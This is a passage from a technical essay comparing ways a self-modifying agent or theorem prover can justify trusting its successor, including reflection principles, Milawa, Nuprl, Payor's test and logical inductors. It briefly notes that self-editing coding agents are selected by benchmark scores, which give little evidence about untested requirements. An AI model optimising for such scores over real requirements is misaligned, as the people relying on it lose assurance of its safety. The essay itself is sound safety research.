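Some of Eval's limits would also affect such an agent. Eval runs only on Linux machines with one family of processors. The proof does not model the processor's instruction cache or the permissions for writing to code memory. Memory used for new code is never freed, so an agent that loaded a new suggester at every step would eventually run out of memory and halt.

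Candle itself is finished. According to Sewell and colleagues, loading its basic library takes 4,356 calls to Eval and 98 seconds, compared with 75 seconds for the same library in HOL Light. The developers have since added a verified operation for fast computation to its kernel, and two journal articles on Candle came out in 2025, according to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*. The project now lists Candle among its "less active" branches. One by-product is a verified checker for proofs stored in OpenTheory files, a format for exchanging proofs between HOL systems. A self-replacing system needs a very similar program to read a proof of unknown origin from a file and reliably accept or reject it.

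The checker now exists, and the reflection principle has existed since 2015, but they are still separate. A proof that a given robot survives would need both, and a reflection library that works at the scale of Botworld was still unfinished in 2017.

Meanwhile, self-improving agents that don't prove anything have become an active research topic. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that edit their own code and build a tree of modified versions. The usual methods for growing the tree favour versions that score higher on software engineering benchmarks, assuming that these will also have better descendants. A high score is much easier to obtain than a theorem, but it gives little evidence that an agent meets requirements the benchmark doesn't test.

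### What would it cost now?

Four person-years is about a thousand working days. In 2026, AI systems are writing large formal proofs in weeks. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote it in 24 days. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic describes a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher.

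Both projects look much larger than the work that remained on the Botworld agent. Much of that work should also suit AI agents: completing a correctness proof for a short program, showing that axioms hold in a model, and writing automation for quotation. If the comparison is fair, a small team with such systems might finish the Botworld agent in weeks or months instead of years. But this inference is based on two projects in pure mathematics, and there are some reasons for caution.

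Both of those projects could start from theorems that mathematicians had already stated precisely and proved in print. Someone would first have to settle the Botworld agent's design, including which definitions to take as axioms and exactly what a suggester has to prove. AI could help with this too, but mistakes here are harder to catch because a proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

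Machine time would still be a problem, because writing proofs faster does not make the 2015 library scale any better. The agents would have to redesign it, and the new design would have to be fast enough for a suggester that needs a new theorem for every change it proposes. But the suggester is much less far-fetched than it was in 2017, when it was a placeholder for "sophisticated, untrusted code". A current language model fits that description well.

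Even if proofs were easier to produce, one of Kumar and Fallenstein's concerns would remain. They considered it premature to try to prove AI systems safe in general because nobody had a clear specification of what to prove, although in Botworld "this robot is not destroyed" takes one line to define. They saw reflective reasoning as the one area where formal methods could already be useful.

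## How does it compare with other ways of justifying a successor?

Covering t updates with model polymorphism requires assuming that t nested inaccessible cardinals exist. Logicians, developers of theorem provers and researchers on self-modifying agents have found other ways for one system to justify another. Most of them need less set theory, but they accept fewer successors, work for only a limited number of updates, or guarantee less.

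### Ever stronger theories

In 1939, Alan Turing studied theories built by repeatedly adding an axiom that says the theory so far is consistent. The construction starts with a theory S₀, such as ordinary arithmetic. Adding the axiom "S₀ is consistent" gives S₁, adding "S₁ is consistent" gives S₂, and so on. Combining all the finite stages gives a single theory, and the construction continues from there.

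Harrison's *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (1995) surveys this work. Turing showed that such sequences eventually prove every true sentence of the form "for every number x, P(x)", where a computer can check each P(x). Fermat's Last Theorem has this form. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that sequences that add uniform reflection instead of consistency at each stage eventually prove every true sentence of arithmetic.

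Fallenstein and Kumar caution that this is true only in a rather technical sense. The sequences run through infinite ordinals, and there are many ways to describe such an ordinal to a computer. To prove a given true sentence, Turing used a description with the sentence built into it. Somebody who doesn't know that the sentence is true can't tell whether the description denotes an ordinal.

Successors can work down through these stages, which is descending trust again. This approach needs no large cardinals when it starts from arithmetic. The starting theory also has to be more than consistent. Harrison's example is arithmetic plus the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent". This theory is consistent by Gödel's theorem, but adding the statement that it is consistent makes it inconsistent, because its consistency implies that of arithmetic, which contradicts the false axiom.

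The set theory ZF gets one step of reflection for free. It has infinitely many axioms, and for any fixed number N, ZF proves that whatever follows from its first N axioms is true. The argument is short:

1. Suppose that φ follows from the first N axioms but is false.
2. By a theorem of ZF, for any finite list of sentences there is a stage in the construction of the universe of sets that agrees with the whole universe about all of them.
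3. So at some stage the N axioms are true and φ is false.
4. This is impossible, because a valid proof from true axioms has a true conclusion.

HOL cannot use this trick because it has only three standard axioms, and a proof may use them all. The trick works only once in ZF, because a successor's proof may use only the first N axioms, which by Gödel's theorem don't prove reflection for themselves. The successor would have to choose a smaller N for its own successors, and N would keep shrinking with each generation.

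Nuprl, a theorem prover for constructive mathematics, has a reflection *rule* that lets users infer φ after proving that ⌜φ⌝ is provable. This is weaker than the implication "if ⌜φ⌝ is provable, then φ". The rule adds no new theorems if every statement proved to be provable in Nuprl does have a proof.

The rule makes the logic inconsistent if the proofs it refers to may use the same rule. The logic could then prove, for every φ, that if "⌜φ⌝ is provable" is provable, then ⌜φ⌝ is provable. By Löb's theorem, it would prove that every ⌜φ⌝ is provable, and the rule would yield every φ. In *The semantics of reflected proof* (1990), Allen, Constable and colleagues avoid this by assigning a level to each use of the rule. A use at level 5, for example, must rest on a proof that uses the rule only at levels 0 to 4. They show that every proof in this system reduces to one that uses only the primitive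 rules.

Nuprl's rule needs no large cardinals, but it can't replace the engineer's reflection principle because it applies only after somebody has proved that a particular ⌜φ⌝ is provable. The engineer only supposes that the checker will one day accept some candidate.

Douglas Howe came closer to Fallenstein and Kumar's approach in 1992, when he derived the reflection rule from a definition of meaning in a slightly modified version of Nuprl's type theory. The theory's types come in nested universes, and one can define at each level what the terms of the lower levels mean. The universes serve much the same purpose as the nested cardinals, but they are part of the logic, so they require no separate assumption.

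In 1995 Harrison knew of no practical applications of reflection in Nuprl. In *Practical Reflection in Nuprl* (2003), Barzilay, Allen and Constable presented an implementation of reflection that makes the syntax of terms and substitution directly available in the logic. They used it to formalise Tarski's theorem that a logic cannot define its own truth predicate.

### Reflection for speed

Much of the interest in reflection among developers of theorem provers has been about speed. Once a prover has verified a fast procedure, it can run it without a detailed proof each time. Harrison doubted that provers need this. In HOL, every procedure must produce its result through the kernel's basic steps, which takes longer, but usually only by a constant factor. Harrison chose binary decision diagrams as a hard case, because this method of checking logical formulas depends on shared data structures.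 It was about 40 times slower in HOL's basic steps than in a direct implementation.

Harrison found no convincing example of a proof that was feasible only with reflection. Only one major prover had adopted reflection, and even there users made little use of it. Fallenstein and Kumar mention a later success, the verification of the four-colour theorem in Coq, in which a library for this kind of reflection was instrumental.

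Harrison's criticism applies to proofs that somebody could write out in full. The engineer needs reflection for candidates that don't exist yet, and a faster computer would not help with those.

### Comparing a successor with its predecessor

A system can also justify a successor without justifying its own logic, by checking only that the successor is no worse than itself. Milawa, a theorem prover by Jared Davis, replaces its own proof checker in this way. It starts with a simple checker in a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp and moves up through ten more powerful ones (Davis and Myreen, 2015, *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*). The first of these adds rules for propositional logic, and the last accepts whole proof tactics as single steps. Milawa installs a new checker only if the current one accepts a proof that every formula provable with the new checker is already provable with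 the current one. The proofs for the whole sequence contain about 13,000 theorems.

If each checker proves nothing that its predecessor could not, the step can be repeated without limit and the last checker will be as reliable as the first. Trust in the first checker still has to come from outside the system. Davis and Myreen used HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel follows it, and that 8,200 lines of machine code run the kernel correctly. The proof needs no large cardinals, because Milawa's logic deals with finite objects such as numbers and lists, and HOL is strong enough to prove it sound.

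The drawback is that no successor can prove more than the first checker could. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest building an extensible version of HOL with a less strict test. A new checker would have to be *sound*, meaning that every sentence it accepts a proof of is semantically true.

The two tests disagree about a checker that accepts all of HOL's proofs and one additional axiom, "HOL is consistent". Milawa's test rejects it, because by Gödel's theorem HOL has no proof of that axiom (assuming that HOL is consistent). If "semantically true" means true in every model, the soundness test can accept it:

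1. Take any model of HOL. A logic with a model is consistent, so "HOL is consistent" is true.
2. This sentence is about finite trees, which are the same in every model of the kind Fallenstein and Kumar use. So it is true in the model too.
3. By the soundness theorem for HOL, everything that follows from it is also true in the model.

This argument doesn't show that HOL has any models, so it needs no large cardinal. Concluding that the new checker's theorems are true does require a model to exist, and using the new checker to justify a third one requires a stronger assumption. The new checker's theorem "the third checker is sound" is about universes of sets, but when interpreted in a model, it covers only universes small enough to be sets in that model. Each further replacement therefore seems to need another universe inside the last, much as in model polymorphism.

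Soundness can also be harder to prove than the condition Milawa checks. An exact copy of the old checker passes Milawa's test trivially, but passing the soundness test requires proving the whole soundness theorem. Fallenstein and Kumar left comparing the two in practice to future work.

Amin's interpreter tests a change relative to the program's existing behaviour, and accepts it only if it provably preserves old results. This needs no large cardinals and can be repeated without limit, because an extension of an extension still preserves the original results. The interpreter belongs to a tower in which each level runs the one below. The policy for accepting changes at one level is data at the level above, so programs can change the policy too, but only if the change passes the check at that higher level.

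A test of this kind preserves mistakes. If the original interpreter evaluated 1 + 2 to 4, every successor would have to do the same. The test also does little to constrain new behaviour. After an accepted change, an expression that used to cause an error could overwrite the engineer's file. Amin's scheme allows other policies, such as requiring each change to meet a specification. But if the specification also requires all later versions to be safe, the Löbian obstacle returns.

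### Proving that a proof will exist

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) comes closer to the engineer's problem. It uses a toy problem from *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a post by the LessWrong user cousin_it. A program X has to answer whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program in every chain of accepted successors.

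If X accepts Y only when arithmetic proves that Y is a winner, X can't accept itself, for the usual Löbian reason. A relative test, where X accepts Y if arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", accepts every program. By definition, a winner accepts only winners. So arithmetic proves that if the quoted implication is provable, then X accepts Y, and therefore the implication is true. By Löb's theorem, the implication is provable for every Y, so X accepts Y whether or not Y is a winner.

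The post's own solution is to count the steps a program takes to lose. A program that refuses chocolate loses in one step, a program that accepts such a program loses in two, and so on. X accepts Y if arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. Then X accepts itself, and if arithmetic is sound, induction on the number of steps shows that X never loses.

Payor instead changes what must be proved about a successor. Call a program *good* if it says yes to chocolate and if, for every Y it accepts, there is a proof that Y is good. The diagonal lemma allows this circular definition because "good" recurs only inside "there is a proof that". Now let X say yes to chocolate and accept Y exactly when there is a proof that Y is good. Then X is itself good by definition. This argument doesn't use reflection, so X can accept itself.

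X also accepts everything that the simple rule "Y is provably a winner" would accept. It does not accept a program that requires only a proof that *there is a proof* that its successor is good. Payor calls the method brittle, since it works only because the added "there is a proof" comes just before another search for a proof. Payor credits the idea to a proposal made 13 years earlier. Somebody still has to trust the theory's proofs to conclude that every successor will actually take the chocolate.

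The same idea should work for the operating system. Let Good v mean that v never overwrites the file while it runs, and that v installs an update w only if inner HOL proves ⌜Good w⌝. Let v₀ install v only with an inner proof of ⌜Good v⌝. Then the engineer can argue as follows:

1. Ordinary program verification shows Good v₀.
2. Suppose that v₀ installs v₁. Then inner HOL proves ⌜Good v₁⌝, and by uniform reflection, Good v₁ is true.
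3. So v₁ leaves the file alone and installs v₂ only if inner HOL proves ⌜Good v₂⌝. By uniform reflection, Good v₂ is true, and so on for every later version.

Only the engineer uses reflection here, and always for the same inner HOL, so one inaccessible cardinal is enough for any number of updates, including ones that change the proof checker. Nobody has checked this sketch in HOL4, but it uses only the uniform reflection principle that Fallenstein and Kumar's program already provides.

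Model polymorphism requires more than Payor's test, but it can justify some successors that Payor's test can't. Suppose that v₁ has a checker with the additional axiom "inner HOL is consistent". To show Good v₁ for Payor's test, its developers would have to prove that whenever this checker accepts an update, inner HOL could have proved the update good without the axiom, which in general they can't. Under model polymorphism they can assume LCA (t + 1), which implies that inner HOL has a model in which LCA t is true. So inner HOL is consistent, the additional axiom is true in that model, and the rest of the argument is the same as for v₀. Payor's test is therefore strict in the same way as Milawa's, while model polymorphism is closer to the soundness test.

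Payor's test also lets each version conclude only that there is a proof that its successor is good, not that the successor is safe. That is enough for a system that only has to pass a test. The suggester-verifier agent has to prove that installing a successor turns out at least as well as the default, so it could not use Payor's method unchanged.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent might also trust its successors to a high probability without proving anything about them. Researchers at MIRI developed the logical inductor for this, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time. It treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit them forever. According to Payor, logical inductors have a kind of self-trust, in that in the long run they expect their future probabilities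 to agree with their present ones.

A limited tiling theorem holds for agents built on logical inductors. At each step, the agent chooses whichever of two actions has the higher expected utility. Under certain conditions, it eventually expects to do at least as well by making its next 10 choices itself as by leaving them to any given rival rule that is quick to compute, so it has no reason to replace itself with that rule. The same holds for any other fixed number of choices.

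This requires no large cardinals, but the guarantee is much weaker than a proof of safety. It holds only in the limit, and there are several further obstacles:

- The agent has to be able to work out the rival's actions in advance, which is exactly what the Vingean principle says one can't do with a smarter successor. The proof doesn't even cover a rival that looks at its environment.
- The number of steps has to stay fixed. For 10 steps the agent's estimates have to settle for all 1,024 possible sequences of recent actions. If the number of steps grows over time, new estimates may appear faster than the old ones settle.
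- An agent gets no feedback about actions that it never takes, and rewriting its own code is usually one of these.
- Utility depends only on the agent's actions, so the theorem leaves out environments that respond to a prediction of what the agent will do.

Some researchers nevertheless prefer this direction. Abram Demski, one of the few people still working on tiling agents, has "lost interest in the Löbian approach", according to a reply in *All of Towards_Keeperhood's Comments + Replies*. Demski thinks that probabilistic results can be strong enough, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions", and that maximising expected value describes agents better than acting on proofs. Demski would also rather prove safety properties of a whole system than a safety condition for every action, though Löbian reasoning may still matter for cooperation between agents.

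Payor expects that anything that can be made to work with probabilities will also work in logic, once some missing pieces are found. Payor also asks why anyone should trust a probability distribution to be sensible about the safety questions that matter. The reasons for trusting a proof in HOL can be stated fairly precisely, in terms of models and cardinals. The theorem for logical inductors guarantees good estimates eventually, but an engineer about to install an update needs a good estimate now.

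| Approach | What the successor needs | Assumption | Repeatable without limit? | Implemented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing and Feferman's sequences | a safety proof in a theory from an earlier stage | the starting theory is sound | no, each replacement uses up a stage | no |
| Nuprl's rule | a proof that ⌜φ⌝ is provable, using lower levels only | Nuprl is right about which proofs exist | no, levels run out | reflection of syntax, in 2003 |
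| Milawa | a proof that it proves nothing new | the first checker is sound, which HOL4 has verified | yes | yes |
| Soundness test | a proof that everything it accepts is true in all models | HOL has a model | apparently at the price of one more universe each time | no |
| Amin's gate | a proof that old results stay the same | the original behaviour is acceptable | yes | yes, for a small interpreter |
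| Payor's test | a proof that it is good | the theory is sound; for HOL, one inaccessible cardinal is enough | yes | no |
| Logical inductors | a high expected utility | estimates settle even for unfamiliar choices | no, only for a fixed number of steps | no |
| Model polymorphism | a proof of the test sentence | t nested inaccessible cardinals for t updates | yes | the reflection principle, but no self-replacing system |
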